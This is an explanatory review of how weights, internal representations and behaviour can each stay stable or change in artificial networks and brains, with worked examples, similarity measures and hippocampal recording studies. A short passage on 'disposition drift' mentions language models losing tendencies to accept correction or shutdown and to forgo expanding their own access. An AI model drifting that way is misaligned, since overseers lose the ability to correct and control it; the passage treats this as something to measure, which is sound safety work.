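# Stability of weights, representations and behaviour in learning systems

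## Weights, representations and behaviour as three things that can stay stable

A neural network, whether in a brain or a computer, stores what it has learned in its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. In a brain, these connections are synapses. An input produces a pattern of activity across the units, and that activity produces an output, such as a label, a sentence or a movement. Learning changes the weights, so a system that keeps learning keeps changing. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have long studied what has to stay the same for earlier learning to survive. It might be the weights, the internal activity or only the behaviour. These are different requirements, as a network of two units can show.

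Suppose a network takes a single number x as input. Unit A responds with activity 3x, unit B with activity x, and the output is twice A's activity plus five times B's. For x = 1, the activity is (3, 1) and the output is 11. Swapping the two units changes A's incoming weight to 1 and B's to 3, and A's outgoing weight to 5 and B's to 2. All four weights have changed, and the activity for x = 1 is now (1, 3), but the network's behaviour is the same because the output is still 11x. Reversing the signs of the outgoing weights then changes the behaviour without changing the activity, and the output for x = 1 becomes −11.

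Units in large networks can be swapped in the same way. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) describes this for the filters of an image-processing layer, and *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) for hidden neurons in general. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and all of them compute the same function if the neighbouring weights are reordered to match.

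### One distance for each kind of stability

The symbol θ stands for the list of all the weights. The representation of an input x, written h(x), is the activity that x evokes in some layer. The readout g turns that representation into an output, so the whole system computes f(x) = g(h(x)). In a brain, the readout consists of the neurons downstream. In a deep network, h(x) can be the activity of any layer, and the readout is everything after that layer.

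Parametric stability means that the weights change little between two times. The plainest distance is the length of the change,

‖θ′ − θ‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights. For the exchange of A and B it is √26, or about 5.1, in a network whose whole weight vector had a length of only 6.2. This distance gives a weight with no influence on the output the same standing as one on which everything depends. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, a comparison of training methods for language models, therefore also use a Fisher-weighted distance, which counts a weight's change more heavily the more strongly the network's output probabilities respond to that weight. They estimate that response on inputs from the earlier task. Even a distance between weights can thus depend on a choice of inputs.

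Representational stability means that the activity evoked by the same inputs changes little, under a stated measure of similarity. To check it, an experimenter needs to present the same fixed collection of inputs, called a probe set, at both times. Otherwise, a change in the system could not be distinguished from a change in its inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) arrange the responses in a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The simplest distance between two such matrices is the average of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ over the rows. By this measure, exchanging A and B counts as a large change, and there are several defensible positions on whether it should.

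Functional stability concerns the outputs: for the same inputs, over a stated set, they change little. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, define the squared distance between two functions as the expected squared difference of their outputs,

‖f′ − f‖² = E[ |f′(x) − f(x)|² ],

and estimate it by averaging over a batch of examples. Where the output is a probability distribution, as with a language model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. With π₀ for the old model and π for the new one,

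KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y, and one then averages over inputs x. Suppose that a classifier used to give a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and 10% of showing a dog, and now gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.23 (with natural logarithms). With the two models in reverse order it is 0.31, so the order has to be stated too. The classifier's verdict is still "cat", and a cruder measure that counts only changed verdicts, which Klabunde and colleagues list under the name of disagreement, would come out at zero.

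Comparing scores is even cruder. Two versions of a classifier that each get 90 out of 100 cases right may make the same ten errors, or they may have no errors in common and disagree on twenty cases. Constant performance is therefore a weaker property than functional stability, and the literature often reports constant performance where a reader might assume functional stability.

All three kinds of stability are relative to a measure, a span of time and a set of inputs, though for weights the inputs matter only under some measures. The inputs are the easiest to overlook. Benjamin and colleagues take their average over the distribution that the data come from, which covers a small part of all possible inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a test set because its items are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. Shenfeld and colleagues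 use inputs from the newly trained task to compute the KL divergence between a model before and after training, which gives a different quantity from the divergence on inputs from earlier tasks.

Small changes can add up, so a network that looks the same from one day to the next may be unrecognisable after a year. A network that looks the same after a year may also have changed and then changed back. Some apparent change is noise, because language models answer differently each time they are asked. Two measurements of an unmodified model will therefore differ a little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes a null test that measures how far apart two independent samples of the same model appear to be. A later difference of that size is not evidence that the model has changed.

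### What counts as the same representation

A layer of two units might respond to four probe inputs with the activities (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which we can call east, west, north and south, like points on a map. If we later say that this layer's representation "has stayed the same", we could mean at least three things.

The strictest standard of sameness requires each unit to respond to each input as it did before. Neuroscientists who follow individual cells and plot what each one responds to are usually checking for this. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the old and new activity vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the whole map makes a quarter turn, so that east now evokes (0, 1), north evokes (−1, 0) and so on, the cosine is 0 for all four inputs, which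 by this standard means that nothing is left of the old representation.

And yet the map still has its shape. East is as far from north as it was, and opposite west. Sameness of geometry consists in these relations among the inputs, and they can be read off the Gram matrix XXᵀ, where X is the matrix of activities and each entry is the dot product of the responses to two inputs. A rotation replaces X by XQ, with QQᵀ equal to the identity matrix, and so the Gram matrix becomes XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, exactly what it was. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, built on this to obtain centred kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each unit's mean activity, its linear version is

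CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful way to picture it: it is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, when one treats each matrix as a single long vector. Rotating the activity, exchanging units or scaling everything by one factor leaves it at 1. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it mainly for comparing separate networks, but it serves equally well for one network at two stages of training, a use that *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) mentions. A related tool, aligned cosine similarity, first finds the rotation that best fits one set of activities to the other and then takes the ordinary cosine.

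Ignoring rotations is sometimes wrong. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations with a fixed axis from "dark" to "bright", where a rotated copy would mean something else. Output units always have fixed meanings. If a measure allowed them to be swapped, two classifiers would count as equivalent even when one was certain of "cat" and the other of "dog".

The loosest standard is that the same information remains available. The tool here is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced: a simple classifier of the form

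ŷ = g(W h + b),

where g stands for the probe's own output function. One fits W and b afresh to the activity h in order to predict some property of the input, and leaves the network itself untouched. Return to the map and multiply the first unit's activity by ten, so that east lies at (10, 0) and west at (−10, 0). A probe can tell east from west and north from south, just as before, and the information is all there. The geometry is not the same, however, and CKA falls to 0.71. (The cosine for each of the four inputs is still 1, because cosine similarity takes no account of length.) Now, starting again from the original map, silence the second unit instead. North and south both evoke (0, 0), and no probe of any kind can separate them. CKA is again 0.71. The stretch destroyed nothing and the silencing destroyed a distinction, and the two scores agree to two decimal places. A middling CKA is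 a poor guide to whether anything has been forgotten.

Kornblith and colleagues considered similarity scores that ignore stretches as well as rotations. They rejected them partly because the scale of a direction affects how a network learns from it, and partly because such a score can fail to distinguish between representations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, the score is the same for every representation of full rank, meaning one in which no input's activity is a weighted sum of the others'. Linear probes have the same problem. With that many units, a probe can fit any labelling, even a random one, so its accuracy is informative only on inputs that were not used to fit it.

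A failed probe does not prove that information is gone. On the original map, no straight line separates {east, west} from {north, south}, so a linear probe fails there, although a probe with a hidden layer could learn the distinction. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats linear decodability as narrower than the presence of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in anything downstream. A freshly fitted probe also has an advantage over the network's own readout, because the probe is fitted to the current representation while the readout has to use its existing weights.

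### Forgetting, learning and drift

A learner has to change to take in anything new, and the changes can damage what it has already learned. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces this stability-plasticity dilemma to Stephen Grossberg's 1982 work. When an artificial network trains on a second task, its weights move towards values that suit that task, whether or not they suit the first, and performance on the first can collapse. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) demonstrated this, contrary to early researchers' hope that the many small updates would largely cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget much less under comparable conditions. As van de Ven and colleagues explain, the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack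 of capacity. Catastrophic forgetting is defined as a loss of performance, so the old representation may or may not be lost too.

Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for a gradual change in the neural activity that a familiar task evokes, even though the animal still performs the task as well as before. They have found it in several species. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition meant to fit both brains and artificial networks. It defines a task as a group of inputs over which a system has to make decisions, such as images to classify, places in an enclosure or odours to tell apart. Drift is then a change in the representation of a task that accumulates over time, does not revert to its mean, and leaves performance on the task constant. The change counts as learning if performance improves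 and forgetting if it worsens.

A neuron's response returns to its mean after passing noise but not after drift. Responses vary from moment to moment with attention, the neuron's own excitability and the chance release of transmitter at synapses, so two recordings never match perfectly. If a unit's response scatters around a fixed value with variance σ², the expected squared difference between two recordings is 2σ², whether they are a day or a year apart. If the response instead takes an independent random step of variance σ² every week, the expected squared difference is σ² times the number of weeks between recordings. Two recordings are hardly enough to distinguish these cases, which is why van der Veldt and colleagues recommend long recording periods with as many sessions as possible. They also repeat a caution from Micou and O'Leary that the definition of drift assumes identical inputs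 and behaviour at both times. Experiments with animals seldom meet this condition, so some apparent drift may come from a change in behaviour, such as a mouse running slightly faster.

The definition leaves open two points that matter for comparing studies. First, it refers to the responses of individual neurons, so a population can drift in this sense while its geometry, or the information a probe could extract from it, stays stable. Second, its formal version attributes drift to changes in synaptic weights, but van der Veldt and colleagues also accept that lasting changes in a cell's excitability can produce drift without any synaptic change. An artificial network would store such excitability in its parameters, but if parametric stability in a brain refers only to synapses, the brain's representation can drift while its "weights" stay fixed.

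### Knowledge and dispositions

A sequential learner is supposed to retain both knowledge and behavioural dispositions. Knowledge is what a system can recall or use, such as the capital of Mongolia or the way to solve a quadratic equation. A behavioural disposition is what it tends to do across a broad range of situations, including untested ones. Kaplan defines a language model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to expand its own access or influence. Kaplan calls any change in these tendencies "disposition drift". The name can mislead because "representational drift", as neuroscientists use the term, requires performance to stay constant.

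A model that can state the reasons for refusing a request may still comply with it, and a model that has become more accurate at its task may also have become less likely to accept correction. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) therefore scores alignment-related behaviour separately from task accuracy.

Knowledge and dispositions may also need different kinds of stability. When a network stops giving an answer it used to give, the information may have left the representation, which is representation forgetting, or it may still be there but the readout no longer extracts it, which is suppression. Suppressed knowledge has in a reasonable sense survived, because a new readout or a better question could recover it. It is harder to say this of a disposition. A model whose activations still distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, but which now answers both, has kept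 the distinction and lost the tendency to refuse. For a disposition to survive, the output has to stay stable over a much wider set of inputs than any probe set contains. A battery of questions can show that a disposition has changed, but an unchanged score is evidence about untested situations only to the extent that they resemble the questions.

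## What stability at one level guarantees about the others

Perfect parametric stability guarantees stable representations and behaviour, because an exact copy of a network's weights computes the same function as the original. The copy must also start from the same internal state, since a brain or a recurrent network carries activity over from one moment to the next, and some systems draw random numbers while producing an output. Every other guarantee depends on further conditions, most of which can be seen in a network small enough to work out by hand.

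The network takes two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and computes

h = Wx,  y = a·h,

where W is a two-by-two matrix of incoming weights, h the representation and a the readout. At the start W is the identity matrix and a = (1, 1), so the representation is a copy of the input and the output is x₁ + x₂.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Suppose further learning rotates the code by 90 degrees. W now has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so the input (1, 0) evokes (0, 1), and the input (0, 1) evokes (−1, 0). If the readout changes to (−1, 1) to compensate, the output is −1 · (−x₂) + 1 · x₁, which is still x₁ + x₂ for every input. The weight vector had a length of 2 and has moved by √8, or 141% of that length.

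Both layers had to change for this to work. With the old readout (1, 1), the rotated code still gives the right output for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it gives −1 instead of 1. The error comes from pairing the new code with the old readout. The rotation is reversible, so no information is lost, and a newly fitted linear probe would recover everything.

Any invertible matrix Q works as well as a rotation, because applying its inverse on the readout's side cancels the effect of replacing W by QW. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of optimal weights for two-layer linear networks and found that it allows almost any hidden representation. In one demonstration, they chose weights for which the representations of items formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still placed the items correctly in a hierarchy of categories. They also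 used an optimiser on a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. It rearranged the activity evoked by 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. Only the labels had to stay the same, so the outputs behind them may have shifted, but changes that preserved the outputs exactly also scrambled the geometry of the representations.

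Nonlinear networks have fewer of these freedoms than linear ones. Many use the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0), which turns negative values into zero. The 90-degree rotation no longer preserves the output in a ReLU network, because for positive inputs the activity −x₂ becomes zero and the output is x₁ alone. Rescaling still preserves the output. Since max(αz, 0) = α·max(z, 0) for any positive α, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α changes nothing downstream. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call weights related in this way "observationally equivalent". Each hidden unit can have its own α, so a layer of a thousand units has a thousand continuous degrees of freedom in addition to all the possible orderings of its units.

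*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of other components. With the tanh activation function, reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Batch normalisation, which standardises a unit's activity across a batch of examples, cancels any positive rescaling of the incoming weights. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the "queries" and "keys" affect the attention weights only through their dot products, so an invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys. Reordering units is the most general symmetry. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it works with any activation function, whereas continuous rescaling fails with tanh.

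### How much behaviour reveals about the inside

Identical behaviour alone implies nothing about how far the weights or the representation have moved, but it can narrow the possibilities considerably when one knows the architecture. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that one can often reconstruct a ReLU network's weights from its input-output behaviour, up to reordering and rescaling, if the network has no further symmetries. Networks with further symmetries are not vanishingly rare. For instance, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights without changing the output. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) investigates which conditions rule out such cases.

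For the last layer of a language model or classifier there is a stronger result. These models score each possible output by the dot product of the representation f(x) with a vector g(y) belonging to that output, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a proof that two such models with identical probabilities for all inputs have last-layer representations related by an invertible linear map. The reason is short. The log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities is

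log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If there are as many linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the representation has dimensions, the log-ratios form a system of linear equations with one solution for f(x). The theorem therefore requires these differences to span the representation space, which is easily satisfied by a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens. If a linear probe can extract something from one of the two representations, another linear probe can extract it from the other. No comparable result is known for earlier layers.

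Two models can assign nearly identical probabilities and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the vectors g(y) changed places and the representations moved with them. As they raised the length of these vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations, a similarity score that ignores any invertible linear map, never rose above 0.001. When a model puts almost all its probability on one output, the KL divergence depends very little on how the rest is spread over the others, yet that spread carries much of the information about f(x).

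These pairs were constructed, and there is no particular reason to expect training that starts from the old weights to end in such an arrangement. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained from separate random starting points. In one classifier, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses, although their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so the case is better evidence about models with equal scores than about models with nearly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues also propose a distance that gives more weight to improbable outputs, and prove that a small distance between two models' outputs limits how much their representations can differ. For the image classifiers, this bound was too loose to be informative.

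Closeness of outputs is no better a guide to weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, ask whether two networks with similar outputs must have similar weights once one is free to rewrite either network in an equivalent form. They give the counterexample

g(x) = k·max(kx₁, 0) − k·max(kx₁ − x₂/k², 0).

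For inputs between −1 and 1, the two terms almost cancel, and the output of g never exceeds 1/k in size. At k = 100, g is within 0.01 of a network that always outputs zero. But g rises very steeply across a narrow strip, and only large weights can produce such a slope. As k grows, g approaches zero, while every set of weights that computes it moves further from zero.

Berner and colleagues recover a guarantee about the weights of two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms by comparing slopes as well as outputs. They require each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to be balanced in size, and no two units may have incoming weights that point in the same or opposite directions. If the slopes of two such networks differ by at most δ, the second network's function can be computed with weights that are each within 4√δ of the first network's. For example, a slope difference of 0.0001 allows each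 weight to differ by up to 0.04.

### Tiny changes that reverse every output

In the earlier linear network, W is the identity and a = (1, 1). Multiplying W by 100 and dividing a by 100 gives a = (0.01, 0.01) and leaves the output at x₁ + x₂. After this rescaling, the weight vector has a length of about 141, and reversing the sign of a moves it by 0.028, or 0.02% of its length. The representation does not move, yet every output changes sign. Before the rescaling, the same reversal moves the weight vector by 141% of its length.

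The exact change in the output shows where the difference comes from:

Δy = Δa·Wx + a·ΔWx + Δa·ΔWx.

A change in one layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so a tiny change in the readout has a large effect when W is large. As Berner and colleagues note, on a bounded set of inputs the outputs vary continuously with the weights, at a rate that is bounded near any given setting. For any network and any tolerance, the weights can therefore move by some amount while the outputs stay within that tolerance, but the amount depends on the network. To keep the output for (1, 0) within 0.01 of its old value, the first readout weight can move by 0.01 in the original network and by only 0.0001 in the rescaled one. Knowing the percentage by which weights moved is therefore little help in judging behaviour without knowing this sensitivity, and Benjamin and colleagues found no consistent correlation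 between the size of weight changes and the size of output changes during training.

Dinh and colleagues used rescaling to criticise a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. According to this explanation, good networks sit at "flat" minima, where changing the weights raises the error only slowly. Rescaling can make most measures of sharpness arbitrarily large without altering the function. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) has a related result for deep linear networks, where sharpness can be arbitrarily high if one layer's weights are small enough, as the readout's are here.

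If every weight receives independent noise of small variance σ², the expected squared error for the input (1, 0) is about 3σ² in the original network and 10,000σ² in the rescaled one. A system with unreliable synapses would therefore do much better with the original. Braun and colleagues proved that, among all two-layer linear networks that solve a task equally well, those least disturbed by weight noise share a single Gram matrix, so their representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data imposed this limit. Behaviour can therefore fix the geometry of a representation, provided that something keeps pushing the network towards the most noise-resistant weights. Even then, individual units can exchange roles, so noise could still move a system among equivalent solutions.

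The output can also reverse while the representation barely changes, if the readout depends on a direction in which activity varies little. If an input evokes the activity (10, 0.01) and the readout is (0, 100), the output is 1. If the activity changes to (10, −0.01), the same readout gives −1, although the cosine similarity between old and new activity is 0.999998. Similarity scores mostly reflect the large components of activity, which the output may not depend on. Braun and colleagues illustrate a related weakness of linear predictivity, which measures how well regression predicts one network's activity from another's. In their simulations, the scores depended mainly on what sort of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

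### Inputs outside the probe set

If W again starts as the identity, with a = (1, 1), changing one weight can make the rows of W (1, −2) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) still produces the representation (1, 0) and the output 1. The input (0, 1) now produces the representation (−2, 1) and the output −1 instead of 1. An experimenter who tested only (1, 0) would record perfect representational and functional stability.

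Adding (0, 1) to the probe set would be enough to determine this network's function, because a linear function of two variables is fixed by its values at two linearly independent inputs. For nonlinear networks, a fixed probe set may not be enough. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every probe, its outgoing weights can change to any values without affecting the probe results, but the change can still alter the output when an untested input activates the unit.

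Braun and colleagues altered the first-layer weights of their digit classifiers only in directions that the training images never occupy, such as those belonging to border pixels that are always blank. Test error did not rise, because the test images don't occupy those directions either. But when they added noise to the images, the altered networks did worse than the unaltered ones. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) constructs weight changes that leave the loss unchanged on a particular finite batch of data. Its automated search also found symmetries in pretrained transformers. Untested inputs matter most for behavioural dispositions.

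### The null space of the Jacobian

For small changes there is a general rule. Let Δθ be the change in the weights and Δf the resulting change in the outputs for a chosen set of inputs. Then

Δf ≈ JΔθ,

where J, the Jacobian, has a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that weight. The null space of J consists of all changes with JΔθ = 0. To first order, moving the weights in these directions has no effect on the chosen outputs.

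The linear network has six weights, listed here as the four entries of W row by row and then the two of a. The Jacobian at the starting point has the row (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for the input (1, 0) and the row (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) for (0, 1). The weight that changed by −2 in the last example is second in the list, so the predicted change in output is 0 for (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1). Both predictions are exact. The null space has five dimensions if the probe set contains only (1, 0), and four if it contains both inputs. A network with a million weights and a thousand measured outputs has a null space of at least 999,000 dimensions. A learner can therefore change its weights in a great many directions without disturbing what it does on a limited set of old inputs.

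The rule is reliable only for small steps. A slight rotation of the code, with a matching rotation of the readout, lies in the null space for both inputs. But the null space is flat, while the set of equivalent networks is curved and touches it only at the starting point. If the weights keep moving in a straight line in the rotation's initial direction, the outputs are 1% too large after a movement of 10% of the weight vector's length. After 100% they have doubled, although the Jacobian from the starting point still predicts no change. The rule also fails for a large rotation that follows the curve. For the 90-degree rotation, it predicts that the output for (1, 0) will change by −2, but the true change is zero. The missing +2 is the interaction between the two layers, Δa·ΔWx, which a first-order rule leaves out.

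### The Fisher approximation

When the outputs are probabilities, the corresponding rule for the KL divergence between the old model and the new one is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average over inputs and outputs of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights. There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights have not moved. Shenfeld and colleagues use this matrix in their Fisher-weighted distance, and elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for reducing forgetting, keeps only its diagonal.

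Suppose the linear network's output y goes through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) to give the probability of one of two classes. An output of 1 then gives a probability of 73%, and reversing the tiny readout in the rescaled network lowers this to 27%. For the input (1, 0), the true KL divergence is 0.46. The Fisher approximation gives 0.39, which is a fair estimate and much better than the plain distance of 0.02%.

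The approximation breaks down for other large steps. It again gives 0.39 for the 90-degree rotation, although no output changes. It gives zero for the straight-line step that doubles the outputs, although the true divergence is 0.08. So the distance moved in the Fisher metric cannot prove whether behaviour has changed after a large step.

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, identify the cause, which is that the approximation treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and misses the interactions between layers. They report several cases in which even the exact quadratic formula preserved accuracy poorly on a sequence of tasks. This suggests that shortcuts such as keeping only the diagonal do not cause all the failures of methods based on F. Their own method simplifies the activation functions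 but keeps the interactions between layers, so it is exact for a linear network.

### Lazy training

In very wide networks, outputs can change a great deal while the weights and the representation hardly move, even without a lopsided rescaling. For example, a layer might have a million hidden units, each with an activity of +1 or −1 for some input and an outgoing weight of +1 or −1. The output is the sum of each unit's activity times its weight, divided by 1,000, the square root of the number of units. If the signs are random, the output is typically about 1 in size. If every outgoing weight then moves by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the output, each weight changes by only 0.1%, but the output rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 1. The incoming weights move on the same small scale during training, so the hidden activity is nearly constant too.

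Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term "lazy training" for cases in which a model behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They trace the effect to scale, and regard width as only one way of producing it. If one multiplies a model's output by a large factor α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same data. For the squared error, training is lazy when

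‖f(θ₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1.

Here f(θ₀) is the outputs at the start, y* is the targets, Df is the Jacobian, and D²f describes how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move. When the ratio is small, the outputs reach their targets before the Jacobian changes much. Multiplying the model by α multiplies D²f by α and the squared Jacobian by α², so the ratio shrinks as α grows, provided the initial outputs stay small. The normalisation matters for the same reason. If the million products had been divided by a million instead of 1,000, each weight would have had to move by 1 to raise the output by 1, and training would not have been lazy.

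Chizat and colleagues showed that an image classifier's behaviour can change substantially while its features stay nearly fixed. They trained widened networks in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The ReLU units were active for the same inputs after training as before, with an average agreement of 100%. Yet test accuracy reached 61.7% for VGG-11 and 56.7% for a ResNet, compared with 10% for guessing. With ordinary training, the same architectures reached 89.7% and 91.0%. Chizat and colleagues conclude that networks that perform well in practice are far from the lazy limit.

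Lazy training is a poor model of ordinary deep learning, but it shows that a network's behaviour can change a lot while its weights and representations barely move. It also makes retention easier to analyse, because as long as the Jacobian stays constant, weight changes within its null space preserve the old outputs, however many steps the learner takes.

### Which stability implies which

Most of the implications depend on the readout, on the inputs or on the size of the change.

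| What stays the same | What follows | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, exactly | The same representations and outputs for every input | The rest of the internal state, and any random draws, must also be the same |
| Weights, nearly | Similar representations and outputs | Only if the change is small relative to the network's sensitivity; fails in rescaled and lazy networks |
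| Representation on the probe set, exactly | The same outputs on the probe set | The readout must be unchanged; nothing follows for other inputs, or for the weights |
| Representation, nearly | Similar outputs | The readout must be unchanged and must not amplify the directions that moved |
| Geometry of the representation | The same information for a linear probe | Outputs stay the same only if the readout rotates with the code |
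| Outputs on the probe set | Nothing about other inputs in general | For a linear function, enough independent probes determine all outputs |
| Outputs for every input, exactly | Nothing about how far the weights moved | In ReLU networks without further symmetries, the weights are fixed up to reordering and rescaling |
| Outputs for every input, exactly | Nothing about representations in general | In softmax models, the last layer is fixed up to an invertible linear map if the vectors span the space; in the two-layer linear networks most robust to weight noise, the hidden layer is fixed up to rotation or reflection |
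| Outputs, nearly | Nothing about weights or representations in general | A small KL divergence is not enough; stricter distances give guarantees for some architectures |

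## Recordings of the same neurons over weeks

In a small linear network, a code can rotate and a readout can follow it without affecting behaviour. Testing whether brains do anything similar requires finding the same neurons again after days or weeks. A common expectation is that they will still have the same function. Zaki and Cai (2024), in *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, describe the idea behind this expectation, the "stable memory engram": a sparse group of cells is active while an animal learns something, many of them become active again during sleep or rest, and many do so again when the animal remembers. There is good evidence for this over short periods. Mau, Hasselmo and Cai (2020), in *The brain in motion*, cite an experiment on the amygdala in which reactivation of cells active during learning correlated with the animals' recall several days later.

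However, partial reactivation after a few days does not rule out large changes over a month. Many earlier experiments could not detect such changes because they recorded different neurons each day.

### Finding the same cells again

Most of the recordings that can detect it use calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers use a virus to give neurons the gene for a protein, such as GCaMP6, that glows more brightly when calcium is present. They then film the cells through a glass window in the skull or a thin lens in the brain. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) used software to find neighbouring pixels in each day's film whose brightness rose and fell together. The software treated each such patch as a possible cell and matched patches across days by position and surroundings. The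 researchers then checked every match by eye, and left a cell out on any day when they were unsure of it.

If researchers mistake a cell for its neighbour, they will see drift where there is none. Missing cells are a more common problem, because the software cannot detect a neuron that stays silent all day. In *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics*, a little over 50% of cells could be found again after two weeks. Driscoll and colleagues point out that because cells needed some activity to be identified, they may have underestimated how often cells gain or lose a role in the task. The method also works for only a limited time, because the virus makes neurons produce more and more of the protein over the months. Driscoll and colleagues stopped imaging once the protein had entered the nuclei of several cells, a sign that the signal was no longer reliable.

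Changes in neural activity count as drift only if the animal has finished learning before recording begins. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, mice practised on two running tracks for 8 to 11 days before imaging began. The researchers then imaged more than 1,000 cells per mouse every other day for two weeks. They switched which track the mice ran in the morning and which in the afternoon, so that a daily rhythm could not be mistaken for a difference between places.

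To measure how far a whole population has drifted, researchers train a decoder, often a linear classifier, to predict something such as a left or right turn from the activity of all the recorded cells on one trial. They fit its weights to some of the first day's trials and measure its accuracy on the rest. They then apply the same weights to the same cells' activity a week or a month later. If accuracy falls, the old weights no longer fit the code as well. A second decoder, fitted on the later day, works as a linear probe and shows whether the information is still there. The brain's own readout differs from both decoders because it has access to far more cells than any microscope can record, and it may change its weights too.

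### Place cells on a familiar track

The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot, called the cell's place field. In one experiment, four mice ran back and forth on an 84-centimetre track in ten sessions over 45 days, wearing microscopes that weighed less than two grams. The microscopes recorded between 515 and 1,040 cells in each mouse. About 31% of the cells were active in any given session, but more than half of all the cells were active in only one or two of the ten sessions, and fewer than 3% in all ten. A cell with a place field in one session had about a 25% chance of having one five days later, and about a 15% chance after thirty days.

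The cells that did return nearly always returned to the same place. Their place fields shifted by a median of 3.5 centimetres, compared with a typical field width of 24 centimetres. A decoder fitted on one day could therefore still locate the mouse thirty days later, with a median error of no more than about 13 centimetres, compared with about 7 on the same day. The decoder used only cells with place fields on both days, so the result shows that a lasting minority carries enough information to locate the animal, but does not show how well a fixed readout of all the cells would have done. Mau and colleagues likewise conclude that the 15–25% of neurons that keep their spatial firing for weeks are enough for accurate decoding.

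The code in this experiment changed mainly through cells dropping out and coming back, but the kind of change is harder to identify in other experiments. The six mice in *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* explored a cylinder and a box for three weeks, and their place fields were stable within a day but not across days. The third week's pattern was already present in the second week but not in the first, and the share of place cells rose from 20% to 25%. Spatial tuning apparently improved during the first week, so some of the early change was probably due to learning.

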